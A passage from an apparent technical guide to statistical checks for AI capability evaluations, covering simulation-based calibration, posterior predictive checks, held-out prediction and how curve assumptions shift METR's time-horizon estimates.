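SBC can also test the faster approximations that analysts use when MCMC takes too long. Talts and colleagues found that an automatic form of variational inference gave strongly biased slopes even in a simple regression. Integrated nested Laplace approximation was only slightly biased when they used it to map HIV prevalence in Kenya. They judge it suitable there, where about 5% of people have the virus, but not in a country with a prevalence of 0.1%, because most counts would be zero. Evaluations of very hard tasks also produce many zeros, so an approximation that works at moderate success rates needs another check before analysts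 use it on such tasks.

### Running the check in a small evaluation

The main disadvantage of SBC is that it requires fitting the model hundreds or thousands of times, though this matters less when the dataset is small. If fitting a table of four agents and 12 tasks takes five seconds, 1,000 fits take 83 minutes on one processor core or about 10 minutes on eight. None of these fits requires running the agents again. An item response model with ten thousand unknowns would take much longer to check, although an analyst could test the same code on a smaller table first.

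The simulations can also serve as a recovery study, because each one provides a true value and an estimate. Unlike a recovery study, SBC doesn't require the analyst to align the scales of the true values and the posterior draws, because the priors determine where zero lies for both. Shifting each set to have a mean of 0 would invalidate the ranks. If the analysis rescales every posterior draw, for example by fixing the scores of two reference systems, the analyst has to apply the same rescaling to the true values before ranking them.

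Each MCMC draw depends on the previous one, so neighbouring draws tend to lie all above or all below the true value, which produces too many extreme ranks. Talts and colleagues therefore thin the chain, keeping only some of the draws. If 4,000 draws have an effective sample size of 400, the analyst keeps every tenth one. If the effective sample size is smaller than the number of draws needed, the analyst runs the chain for longer. Talts and colleagues take irregularities that remain after thinning as strong evidence that the sampler isn't exploring the whole posterior.

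Talts and colleagues note that even a few simulations can expose gross errors, and they suggest grouping neighbouring ranks so that each histogram bar has an expected count of about 20. With 160 simulations and 1,023 draws in each, the 1,024 possible ranks can form eight bars of 128 ranks. Small errors are hard to see in so few bars but easier to find in a plot of the cumulative share of ranks, which is how Talts and colleagues noticed the slight bias in the HIV analysis.

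### Checking the posterior for the data at hand

A vague prior can make SBC test a program on data that no real evaluation would produce. Suppose the priors on capability and difficulty are normal, each with a standard deviation of 5. About half of all pairs of system and task would then have a chance of success below 1% or above 99%. Most of the simulated tables would contain long rows of identical results, and passing SBC on them might be little evidence that the program computes the posterior correctly for a table with many intermediate success rates. SBC can't be run at all with a completely flat prior, because there is no way to simulate from one.

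An analyst can remedy this by using more realistic priors or by selecting among the simulated datasets. Modrák and colleagues prove that a correct posterior gives uniform ranks in any subset of simulations chosen using only the simulated data. An evaluator who expects success rates between 20% and 80% could therefore discard simulated tables with rates outside that range before fitting the model. This saves computing time and focuses the check on relevant data.

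Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues developed another option in *Posterior SBC*, for use after the real results are in. The posterior from the real data takes the place of the prior. As *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes it, the analyst:

1. draws parameter values from the posterior given the observed data,
2. simulates a new dataset from each set of values,
3. fits the model to the observed and simulated data together,
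4. ranks each value from step 1 among the new posterior draws.

For the invented evaluation of 12 tasks with five runs each, this could mean simulating another 12 tasks from each posterior draw and fitting the model to all 24 tasks. The ranks should be uniform for the same reason as before, because the posterior after one dataset is the prior for the next.

*Posterior SBC* applies the method to a simple multilevel model, a model based on differential equations, and a neuroscience model fitted with neural networks. The method is useful when a sampler works for some datasets but not others. However, the combined dataset is larger than the real one, so the check could miss a sampling problem that occurs only when data are very scarce. The draws in step 1 come from the program under test, so a program that always returns the prior would again pass unless the analyst ranks a quantity that depends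 on the data.

### SBC in a study of LLM decisions

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, used SBC in a study of how language models make decisions under uncertainty. An option's subjective expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the decision-maker thinks they are. The statistical model gives each system a latent number, α, for how reliably it chooses the option with the highest expected utility. When α is 0 the system chooses at random, and as α grows it chooses the best option more consistently. The analysis has the same structure as a latent-capability analysis, with an unobserved number inferred from a limited set of choices, although α isn't a capability score.

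Helzner first checked the model on a small design with 15 options and three possible outcomes. He simulated 999 datasets and fitted each with a single chain, keeping every fourth of 3,996 draws. He grouped the 1,000 possible ranks into 20 bars, each with an expected count of about 50. The ranks were consistent with uniformity for α and the parameters describing the system's beliefs and preferences.

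In the recovery study, however, only α had usefully precise estimates. The data could barely distinguish a change in beliefs from a compensating change in preferences, so the estimates of both were poor. Helzner emphasises that this doesn't contradict the SBC result. A correct posterior can be wide, with strongly correlated parameters, and no version of SBC measures whether it is narrow enough to be useful. Checking that requires recovery errors, interval widths or posterior contraction.

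He then applied the model to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which chose among insurance claims to investigate and among gambles on urns. Each system made 300 choices at each of five temperatures in each task. The estimates of α for GPT-4o fell as temperature rose in both tasks, while the results for Claude were inconclusive.

The earlier SBC result didn't cover this application, which had a larger dataset and a different prior on α. The prior's median was about 20 for the insurance task, compared with 1 in the small design. Helzner therefore checked α again at the scale of the application, running SBC for GPT-4o on the insurance task and reusing the result for Claude. He repeated the check for the urn task because it has four possible outcomes and a different prior.

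In his account, SBC certifies the combination of "(prior, likelihood, sampler)" and doesn't use a real system's choices, so it is reasonable to reuse a result when all three stay the same. But he acknowledges that reusing the insurance result was an approximation, because the analysis describes each option with numbers derived from the system's own written assessment, and the two systems wrote different assessments. He also ran recovery studies with 20 simulated datasets for each system and task, enough to reveal large errors but not small ones.

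The same check would fit easily into the HiBayES workflow, which doesn't include SBC but already simulates data from the priors.

### When the simulator and the model share a mistake

The program that read every result twice failed SBC because the simulated runs were independent. Suppose instead that the program is correct but the real runs come in identical pairs, perhaps because a cache returns the same answer twice. Treating ten such runs as independent produces the same overly narrow posterior. SBC would not detect this, because it simulates independent runs, as the fitted model assumes.

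SBC also can't show whether repeated runs of a task are correlated. A model that ignores the correlation could pass SBC with any number of simulations and any choice of test quantities. If the analyst simulates correlated runs but fits a model that treats them as independent, a U-shaped histogram would show how much the correlation matters, but not whether the real system has it.

In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 200 flawed statistical programs to test SBC and other checks. The programs covered 14 kinds of mistake, such as assuming too little variation in counts or leaving out a level of a hierarchical model, and all of them ran normally and passed ordinary software tests. SBC alone could not detect mismatches between the model and the data. Combined with posterior predictive checks and sampler diagnostics, it helped catch 62% of the flawed programs,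 while 2% of the correct ones raised a false alarm.

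## Posterior predictive checks and held-out prediction

Unlike SBC, a posterior predictive check uses the real results. The analyst uses the fitted model to simulate the whole evaluation many times, then looks for differences between the real and simulated results.

### Simulating the evaluation again

Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, built on earlier work by Donald Rubin and others to give the method its general form. It has four steps:

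1. Draw one set of parameter values from the posterior.
2. Simulate a replicated dataset of the same size as the real one from those values.
3. Calculate a chosen statistic, T, on the replicated data.
4. Repeat this for many draws and see where the real value of T falls among the simulated ones.

The posterior predictive p-value is the share of replicated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one:

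p = Pr(T(replicated data) ≥ T(real data), given the real data)

A value near 0 or 1 means that the fitted model rarely produces data like the real data in this respect. The value is not the probability that the model is true. The check takes little extra computation after an MCMC fit because the draws for step 1 already exist, and the same replicated datasets can be used for any number of statistics.

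In the invented dataset of 12 tasks with five runs each, the system succeeded in 30 of 60 runs, and nine tasks were unanimous, meaning all five runs had the same result. The simplest model gives every run the same chance of success, 0.5. Five runs then all agree with probability 2 × 0.5⁵, or 1/16, so the expected number of unanimous tasks under this model is 12/16, or 0.75. The beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary between tasks, gives an expected number much closer to nine when the correlation ρ between runs of the same task is 0.75.

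| Statistic | Real data | One success probability | Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total successes | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Unanimous tasks | 9 | 0.75 | 8.9 |
| Standard deviation of task success rates | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

The table fixes the success probability at 0.5. Drawing it from its posterior under a uniform prior raises the simple model's expected number of unanimous tasks only to 0.87, and the p-value for nine or more is below one in a million. The total shows no sign of misfit, with a p-value of 0.54.

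But the model was almost certain to pass the check on the total, because a model with a free parameter for the average success rate will nearly always reproduce the average. If the system had succeeded in 50 runs, the posterior would have moved to about 0.82, the replicated totals would have centred on 49, and the p-value would again have been close to a half. A posterior predictive check is informative only if the analyst chooses a statistic that the fit doesn't automatically match.

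Gelman and colleagues also allow the statistic to depend on the parameters, and call such a statistic a discrepancy. To compute a common one, the analyst subtracts the success count expected under the current draw from each task's actual count, squares the difference, divides by the expected variance and sums over tasks. With a success probability of 0.5, this sum is 47 for the real data and averages 12 for replicated data. The analyst calculates both sums for every draw and counts how often the replicated one is larger. This check suits item response models, where the expected count depends on capability and difficulty, both of which are uncertain.

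### Choosing what to compare

Four kinds of statistic are useful for checking capability models. Two of them, the number of sets of runs that all succeed or all fail and the spread of task success rates, reveal correlation between repeated runs. The other two test how the model relates tasks to one another.

A posterior predictive check can examine the agreement between pairs of tasks. *Posterior predictive model checking for multidimensionality in item response theory* explains that if the data have more dimensions than the model allows, results at different tasks are no longer independent given capability and difficulty. Suppose 20 systems attempt two tasks once each. Eight succeed at both, eight fail both, two succeed only at the first and two only at the second. The odds ratio is (8 × 8) / (2 × 2), or 16. If both tasks have difficulty 0 and capabilities are normally distributed with mean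 0 and standard deviation 1, the Rasch model implies an odds ratio of only about 2. The higher observed ratio suggests that the tasks share something besides general capability, such as an unusual tool.

*Simulation Studies Applying Posterior Predictive Model Checking for Assessing Fit* (Sinharay and Johnson, 2003) reports that odds ratios for pairs of questions appeared powerful at detecting several kinds of misfit in common item response models. The distribution of total scores and the correlation between success on a question and the total score were also useful. *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Item Response Theory Models* (Sinharay, Johnson and Stern, 2006) recommends particular statistics for different aspects of fit and reports that graphs of the results were helpful. But odds ratios need more systems than many AI evaluations have. With four systems, about nine in ten simulated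 tables for the pair of tasks above have at least one empty cell, which makes the odds ratio zero, infinite or undefined.

A second statistic to check is the success rate within bands of difficulty. Suppose a model predicts success rates of 80%, 50% and 20% on easy, medium and hard tasks, and the real rates are 95%, 50% and 5%. The overall rate is right, but success falls faster with difficulty than the model predicts. The bands should be based on something other than the results, such as how long the tasks take people. If the analyst sorts tasks by difficulties estimated from the same few runs, some tasks will end up in the hard band because the systems were unlucky on them.

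Gelman and colleagues show why such a breakdown is useful, using the death rates of insured people aged 35 to 64. The p-value for the overall discrepancy was 6.3%, which is hard to interpret, but a plot of replicated datasets beside the real one showed that the model fit poorly mainly at the older ages.

Checks should also look at each system separately, because a check on the total across systems can miss one that the model describes badly. Suppose ten systems each attempt 12 tasks five times, and the analyst fits the same ρ of 0.75 to all of them. Nine of the systems have nine unanimous tasks each, but the tenth has only two. The total is 83, against an expected 89, and under the model the probability of a total that low or lower is about 12%. For the tenth system alone, the probability of two or fewer unanimous tasks is about one in 20,000.

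Gelman and colleagues argue that analysts should choose a statistic that reflects what they want to learn. In an earlier example, models that fitted a sample total poorly also estimated the population total poorly, but could estimate the median very well. They also hold that an analyst can reject a model without having a better one.

The statistician David Draper objected, in a comment printed with their paper, that every choice of statistic implies some alternative. This is true of the number of unanimous tasks, which is worth counting mainly if you suspect that repeated runs are correlated. Draper also thought that a p-value can't settle whether a model is good enough, because that depends on the decision the model has to support. A model that misjudges only the hardest tasks may be fine for comparing two coding agents but useless for deciding whether either can do something dangerous.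 His objection is a good reason to choose statistics based on how the estimates will be used, but it doesn't make the checks less useful.

### Why the p-values are too reassuring

A posterior predictive check uses the real data both to fit the model and to judge it. The replicated data therefore resemble the real data more than they should, and the p-values tend to be too close to 0.5. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) calls these p-values conservative because they fail to detect some wrong models.

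Suppose the analyst of the invented dataset gives each task its own success rate with a separate uniform prior. If that prior is right, a third of new tasks should be unanimous, or four out of 12, and nine or more should be unanimous in only 0.4% of evaluations. The usual check instead simulates new runs on the same 12 tasks from their posteriors. The posterior for a task with five successes has already moved towards 1, so the simulated runs on that task all agree 55% of the time. The expected number of unanimous tasks rises to 5.5, and the p-value for nine or more rises about ninefold, to 3.4%. The evidence against the uniform prior looks weaker because the posteriors have already corrected much of the prior's error.

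The effect grows with the number of parameters. Gelman and colleagues describe a linear model with 200 parameters and 250 observations. A classical test puts the misfit three standard deviations above its expected value. The reference distribution for their own discrepancy is three times as wide, so the same data are only one standard deviation above. They defend this result by arguing that the data are still reasonably close to what the model would produce in a repetition, even if the best fit is worse than it should be. An analyst who mainly wants to predict similar data may accept that argument, but there is less reason to accept it when the aim is to check the model's assumptions. An item response model with a capability for every system and a difficulty for every task can easily have as many parameters relative to its data.

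For hierarchical models, the analyst can reduce the problem by simulating new tasks. The guide for Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian analysis, calls this intermediate approach mixed replication. For each replicated dataset, the analyst draws the parameters of the success-rate distribution from their posterior, then draws 12 new rates from that distribution. The real results on a task then influence the simulated results only through the shared distribution.

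### What few runs can reveal

A check can also pass because there are too few data to fail it. Suppose a system's average success rate is known to be 50%, and the analyst rejects independent runs when the number of unanimous tasks is higher than independent runs would give in 95% of evaluations. These are the chances of detecting a real correlation:

| Design | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
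| 60 tasks, 1 run each | 0% | 0% |
| 12 tasks, 2 runs each | 11% | 82% |
| 30 tasks, 2 runs each | 39% | over 99% |
| 12 tasks, 5 runs each | 63% | over 99% |

With one run per task, every task is unanimous, so unanimity can't reveal correlation between runs of the same task. Even with five runs on each of 12 tasks, the check would miss a correlation of 0.25 more than a third of the time, although such a correlation doubles the variance of each task's success count. An evaluator who reports that a small dataset passed a check should therefore also say how large a violation the check could have detected. The evaluator can estimate this by simulating data from the alternative model, as in a recovery study.

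### Predicting results that the fit has not used

The most direct way to avoid using the data twice is to keep some data out of the fit. In a holdout predictive check, the analyst fits the model to one part of the data and compares the replicated datasets with the other part. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) proves that the resulting p-values are calibrated under certain assumptions. In its experiments, the holdout check detected wrong models more often than the ordinary check did. It also did better than versions of the ordinary check with p-values adjusted to be uniform, which suggests that the adjustment doesn't restore the lost power. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) still describes ordinary and holdout checks in the same terms.

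Holding data out has a serious drawback when there are only 12 tasks. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) points out that the posterior then rests on much less data, which may reduce the power to detect a wrong model. Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset by holding out each part in turn. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the analyst removes one observation, fits the model to the rest, records the probability that the model gives to the missing observation, and repeats this for every other observation. The model's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, and higher is better.

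In the invented dataset, the analyst could leave out one task at a time with all five of its runs. When the omitted task has five successes, the model with a single success probability gives that result a probability of 0.024, while the beta-binomial model, with ρ kept at 0.75, gives it 0.37. Over the 12 tasks, the beta-binomial model scores about 21 points higher, with a standard error of about 6, so even 12 tasks give a fairly clear answer. The comparison is slightly biased because all 12 tasks, including the one left out, were used to determine ρ.

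Refitting the model for every observation takes time, and there are two common shortcuts. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS-LOO) reuses the draws from the full fit. To imitate a fit without a certain result, it gives each draw a weight of one over the probability of that result under the draw, then smooths the largest weights so that a few draws don't dominate. WAIC, the criterion in the HiBayES workflow, starts from how well the full fit explains each observation and subtracts a penalty for having used it:

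WAIC score = Σ [log(average probability) − variance of log(probability)]

The sum is over observations, and the average and variance are over posterior draws. A large variance means that an observation's likelihood varies widely across draws, which usually happens when the observation strongly influences the fit.

Both shortcuts can fail when removing an observation changes the posterior a lot. This is common in small evaluations, for example when a task's estimated difficulty depends on a single result. But small models fit quickly, so an analyst with 12 tasks can fit the model 12 times, leaving out one task each time.

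### Which results to hold out

Held-out results should differ from the fitted data as much as the results the model will have to predict. In the invented dataset, if the analyst leaves out one run from a task with five successes, the beta-binomial model uses the other four successes at that task and gives the left-out success a probability of 0.96. The model with a single success probability gives it 0.49. For the first run at a new task, both models give a success probability of 0.5. The beta-binomial model is therefore much better at predicting repeated runs but no better at predicting a single run at a new task, although its predictions for five runs at a new task are more realistic.

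| Claim | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| The system will do as well if it repeats these tasks | Single runs |
| The system will succeed at a task that only other systems have attempted | All of its runs at that task |
| Systems will do as well on new tasks of the same kind | Whole tasks, for all systems |
| The results extend to other kinds of work | Whole families of related tasks |
| The method will work for the next system | Whole systems |

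Holding out random runs is a poor test of the last four claims because the remaining runs on the same task are often enough to predict the held-out results. METR's comparison of success curves avoided this problem by holding out one system's results on a whole family of tasks.

A test of predictions for new systems can let the analyst see a few of each system's results, if evaluators will use the method that way. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted item response models to language-model benchmarks using 80% of the systems, then tested predictions of full-benchmark accuracy for the rest. On MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, the test covered 220 combinations of a held-out system and a language. Fit to data the model has already seen is weaker evidence of how the method will perform in use, because extra parameters tend to improve that fit even when they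 don't improve predictions. On the English problems, adding a discrimination parameter to the Rasch model lowered the average loss for this kind of fit from 0.420 to 0.383, and a third parameter lowered it only to 0.381.

Held-out results can also test whether intervals are wide enough. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) adds approximate posteriors to a neural-network item response model and checks how often the predictive intervals contain held-out results. Getting the coverage right required treating the question difficulties as uncertain while holding the discriminations fixed.

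*Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* (Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh, 2018) shows that WAIC has two versions for models with latent variables. The conditional version treats each latent variable as a known parameter in the likelihood and corresponds to leaving out one observation. The marginal version first averages over the latent variables and corresponds to leaving out a whole cluster. If the latent variable is a system's capability, the conditional version measures how well the model predicts another result from a system already in the data, and the marginal version measures how well it predicts results from a new system. Merkle and colleagues note that analysts can end up with the conditional version by default, because modelling software usually specifies the likelihood that way. An evaluator who selects a model by WAIC should check which version the program calculated.

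### A check on scientific agents

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) used leave-one-out prediction in a latent-capability analysis of agents. Three networks, each in two scaffolds, worked on tasks (such as identifying unknown ions in a solution) from eight scientific domains. The networks also answered separate knowledge and reasoning questions about each domain. The researchers fitted two-parameter item response models to these answers to estimate two abilities for each network in each domain, then used those abilities to predict success on the tasks.

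The paper compares eight versions of the second model and chooses the one with the best PSIS-LOO score. That version lets the effects of both abilities vary between 16 combinations of domain and scope (how broad the problem is), and gives each of 120 tasks its own effect. In the main text, reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%. The appendix gives 45.2% for knowledge and reasoning together, with a 90% interval from 41.4% to 48.8%. Networks explain more of the variance than scaffolds in all eight versions. The two abilities explain between 31% and 46%, while the scaffold, the level of detail in the tool descriptions and the category of task together explain less than 4%.

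Ríos-García and colleagues checked the chosen version by averaging its leave-one-out predictions for each task and comparing these averages with the real success rates. The averages explained more than 95% of the variance between tasks, and the researchers take this as confirmation that the model generalises beyond the data it was fitted to.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each observation was one network's success count on one task, with one scaffold and one level of detail in the tool descriptions. A task had up to 18 observations, so leaving one out still left many others to estimate the task's effect from. The level of detail made almost no difference to the scores, so the remaining data often included near copies of the held-out result. The check shows that the model can predict how a known network does on a known task in a slightly different set-up, but it doesn't test predictions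 for new tasks or a fourth network.

A second plot groups the observations by their observed success rate and shows that the median prediction in each group is close to that rate. A calibration check groups them by prediction instead and measures, for example, how often the agents succeed when the model predicts 60%. The two checks can give very different results when there are few runs. If every true chance were 50% and each observation had two runs, a perfectly calibrated model would predict 50% for every observation, including the quarter with no successes and the quarter with two.

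All eight versions also use a binomial distribution, so none allows for extra correlation between repeated runs. The main runs were at temperature zero, where repeats are especially likely to agree. Comparing the versions with each other can't reveal an error they all share, but checking the number of unanimous sets of runs might have. The second model also treats the estimated abilities as exact, although the reasoning abilities were estimated from only 20 to 25 questions per domain.

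### Checks on programs with known errors

In a real evaluation, nobody knows whether a model that passes its checks is correct. Xu and colleagues could measure how often the checks work because each of their 200 flawed programs had a correct counterpart. Their posterior predictive checks compared the mean, standard deviation, maximum and number of zeros in simulated data with those in the real data.

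| Check | Flawed programs caught | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SBC | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks | 56% | 0% |
| Held-out prediction | 59% | 0% |
| The last three together | 88% | 2% |

The figures for held-out prediction are optimistic because Xu and colleagues compared each program's score with that of the correct program, which a real analyst doesn't have. When they used the best score from a small library of standard models instead, the combined detection rate of all the checks fell to 78%.

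The 0% in the third row fits the claim that posterior predictive p-values are conservative. Xu and colleagues flagged a program if any of the four statistics was in the top or bottom 1%. If the p-values were uniform, each statistic alone would have flagged about 2% of the correct programs.

One flaw was using a binomial distribution for data from a beta-binomial one. The standard deviation revealed this flaw, and the checks caught nearly all errors of this kind. They were much worse at detecting a wrong link function, the formula that turns capability minus difficulty into a chance of success. Even with the held-out comparison included, the checks caught only 26% of the programs that replaced the correct curve with a straight line cut off at the ends.

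A linear formula and a logistic formula for the chance of success can be almost the same over the range of the data. Between −1 and 1 logits, a straight line can follow the logistic curve to within one percentage point. At −3 logits, the curve gives a 4.7% chance of success and the line gives zero. If an evaluation has only moderately difficult tasks, either formula would pass every check, but the two would give very different forecasts for a much harder task. Comparing success rates by difficulty band could reveal the difference if the evaluation includes some very hard or very easy tasks.

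The checks also missed a fifth of the programs that left out a level of a hierarchical model. Xu and colleagues explain that such a program's predictions are sometimes so wide that they cover the real data anyway.

A failed check alone doesn't identify the error. Xu and colleagues used a simple rule to guess the type of error from the failed checks, and their first guess was right in 61% of the cases the checks caught. Real data may vary more than the replicated data because the model ignores overdispersion, but a prior that is too narrow or that conflicts with the data has the same effect. In a small capability evaluation, an analyst who sees too many unanimous tasks should therefore try a wider prior on the spread between tasks before concluding that the model needs a new term.

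Poor sampling can also make a correct model look wrong. Xu and colleagues trace their false alarms to correct programs whose draws represented the posterior poorly. They left out finite mixtures and Bayesian neural networks because the sampler failed even on the correct programs. The 2% false alarm rate would therefore be higher for models that are hard to fit. If a hierarchical model of 12 tasks shows both divergences and a poor match with the data, the analyst should first rewrite the equations or run the sampler for longer, and then repeat the predictive check on the new draws.

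## How wrong assumptions change capability estimates and forecasts

A capability model can rank systems correctly despite failing a predictive check, and it can forecast badly even after passing every check. To judge how much false assumptions affect the results, an analyst needs to know what the fitted model estimates when those assumptions don't hold.

Suppose a system succeeds in 95% of runs at tasks that take a person 1 minute, 80% at 64-minute tasks and 50% at 512-minute tasks. Its 50% time horizon is then 8.5 hours and its 80% horizon is 64 minutes. METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. Here each doubling lowers them more between 64 and 512 minutes than between 1 and 64, so the curve cannot pass through all three points. If an analyst fits it anyway, with equal numbers of runs at each length, the estimates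 approach a 50% horizon of 10.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 41 minutes as the number of runs grows.

Those values bring the curve as close as possible to the true chances of success, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's true probability to its probability under the model, averaged over the outcomes that the true process generates. Maximum likelihood estimates converge on the parameter values that minimise this divergence, and a Bayesian posterior normally concentrates around the same values.

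With 100 runs at each length, the 95% interval for the 50% horizon extends by a factor of about two in each direction, so it usually contains the true value of 8.5 hours. With 5,000 runs at each length, the interval is about 9.4 to 11.7 hours, which excludes the true value. A moderately wrong curve is therefore less harmful in a small evaluation than in a large one, but a wrong assumption about repeated runs can do serious harm at any size.

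### Intervals that are too narrow

An analyst can measure the harm from a wrong assumption by simulating data from a richer model and fitting a simpler one to them. Here the richer model is the beta-binomial, in which runs of the same task have correlation ρ, and in the simpler one all runs are independent.

With five runs per task and a ρ of 0.75, the variance of the average success rate is four times what the simpler model assumes, so the reported standard error is half the correct one. A nominal 90% interval then extends only 0.82 correct standard errors to each side instead of 1.645, and it contains the true success rate about 59% of the time. For 12 tasks and an observed rate of 50%, the analyst would report an interval of 0.39 to 0.61 instead of 0.29 to 0.71.

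The same calculation for other designs shows that extra runs make the coverage worse:

| Runs per task | Coverage of a 90% interval, ρ = 0.25 | Coverage, ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 86% | 79% |
| 5 | 76% | 59% |
| 8 | 68% | 49% |
| 20 | 51% | 33% |

Each additional run narrows the interval as if it were new evidence, but the error from the choice of tasks stays the same. These figures assume enough tasks for the average to be approximately normal.

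The average success rate is unbiased here because every task has the same number of runs, but it can shift when the numbers are unequal. If one task has 50 runs and 11 others have one each, the pooled success rate mostly reflects the task with 50 runs.

Standard errors based on task averages avoid most of this problem, as does METR's bootstrap over task families. But resampling cannot correct a wrong curve shape, because the analyst fits the same shape to every resampled dataset.

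### A flexible curve for METR's data

Nguyen and Fithian relaxed METR's assumption that the logit of success falls linearly with the logarithm of human time. They used results from 26 systems on 228 tasks in 79 families. Their baseline was the version of METR's curve in which all systems share one slope. This version beat METR's published method on 11 of the 12 scores they used.

Their simpler model replaces the straight line with a flexible curve, f:

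logit(p) = capability − β × f(log₂ t)

Here t is the human time for the task. The curve is a spline, made of smooth cubic pieces joined at several points, and the researchers constrain it so that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. All systems share f and β. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each system, but this didn't improve on the single-slope version. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because each system had its own spline.

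In their fuller model, the one that allows for correlated runs, a task's difficulty has two further terms:

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

All tasks in a family share the family effect, so twenty similar tasks do not count as twenty independent pieces of evidence. This shared effect replaces METR's weights for family size. The family and task effects follow normal distributions whose spreads can change with how long a task takes humans.

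The predicted chance of success at a new task of a given length is an average over the difficulties that such a task might have. Averaging matters when difficulties vary widely. If a system's capability is 2 logits above the average difficulty for that length, the logistic formula gives an 88% chance of success at a task of average difficulty. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 logits, the average chance is only about 77%.

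Nguyen and Fithian compared the models by cross-validation, leaving out a fifth of the families at a time. They used four scores, each with three weightings, one that counted every task equally, one that counted every family equally, and one in between.

The log score and the Brier score (the average squared error) measure the accuracy of the predicted chances of success. The other two scores measure the accuracy of the horizons. The score for the 50% horizon adds a penalty whenever a system fails at a task shorter than its horizon or succeeds at a longer one. The score for the 80% horizon penalizes a failure at a shorter task four times as heavily as a success at a longer one.

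Both new models did better than the baseline on all 12 scores, but this is weaker evidence than 12 separate confirmations because every score uses the same results. For most individual systems, the interval for the improvement included zero. The gains came largely from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Those systems benefited because, on the fitted curve, tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI systems. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of human time.

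Suppose task difficulty rises by 0.3 logits as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, then by 0.5 logits for every doubling after that. A system with a 2-minute horizon would need to gain 0.3 logits to reach 30 minutes, a fifteenfold increase. The next fifteenfold increase, to 7.5 hours, would require almost 2 logits. Both increases would have the same height on METR's plot.

Where the curve is flat, a small error in capability becomes a large error in the horizon. For six systems with METR horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new models substantially changed the 50% horizons, sometimes moving them outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the new success curves were almost the same as the baseline curves.

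Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing horizons alongside a plot of task difficulty against human time. Where the plot is flat, readers can see that human time is a poor predictor of success. They note that METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success on video understanding tasks, so the method may not work for every kind of task.

### Capabilities that survive the wrong curve

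Nguyen and Fithian then plotted the capabilities from their fuller model without converting them to human time. After they shifted and stretched the scale to fit, these capabilities nearly reproduced METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996. The rescaled capabilities were visibly closer to METR's values than the fuller model's own horizons were.

If the horizons have a standard deviation of three doublings, an R² of 0.996 still allows typical differences of about 14%. These differences are small compared with METR's intervals, but they could reverse the order of two models with similar horizons.

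The researchers explain the agreement by the amount of data behind each capability estimate. A system's estimated capability depends on its results at every task, and only some of the tasks lie in the flat stretch, while the conversion to a horizon depends on the curve at one point. A straight line was accurate enough across the whole suite to estimate capability well, but too inaccurate between 2 and 30 minutes to convert it into human time. The researchers add that a more strongly bent curve would have removed the agreement.

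In these data, broad comparisons of capability therefore hold even if METR's straight-line assumption is wrong, but statements about particular numbers of minutes may not. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's plot, but they argue that if the true curve is not straight, the plotted values are better described as capabilities than as time horizons.

### How METR's choices moved its estimates

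In a March 2026 note for METR, Barry examined a wider range of choices. METR had already corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which had penalised steep slopes and so made every success curve too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

A few failures on easy tasks can also make the fitted curve shallow. A single failure reduces the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the logistic curve gives a 99.9% chance of success, compared with 3.0 if it gives 95%. Fitting therefore flattens the curve to reduce these large losses, which raises a strong system's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon.

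Barry demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time. He counted all its attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This made its record strictly better, yet the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

He then tried curves that allow occasional failures on easy tasks, including one that caps the chance of success at 99.5%. He also tried methods that assume no particular formula. For recent systems, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

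The recorded human times are another source of error. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems.

To estimate the size of this effect, he added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and for the strongest systems it is consistent with anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

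| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusted for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Adjusted for noisy human times, one slope for all systems | 7 h 51 min |
| Adjusted for noisy human times, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min |

About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most systems' 50% horizons by less than 10% but lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%, mainly because of a handful of machine learning research tasks on which it did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised the research tasks. He suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect an estimate.

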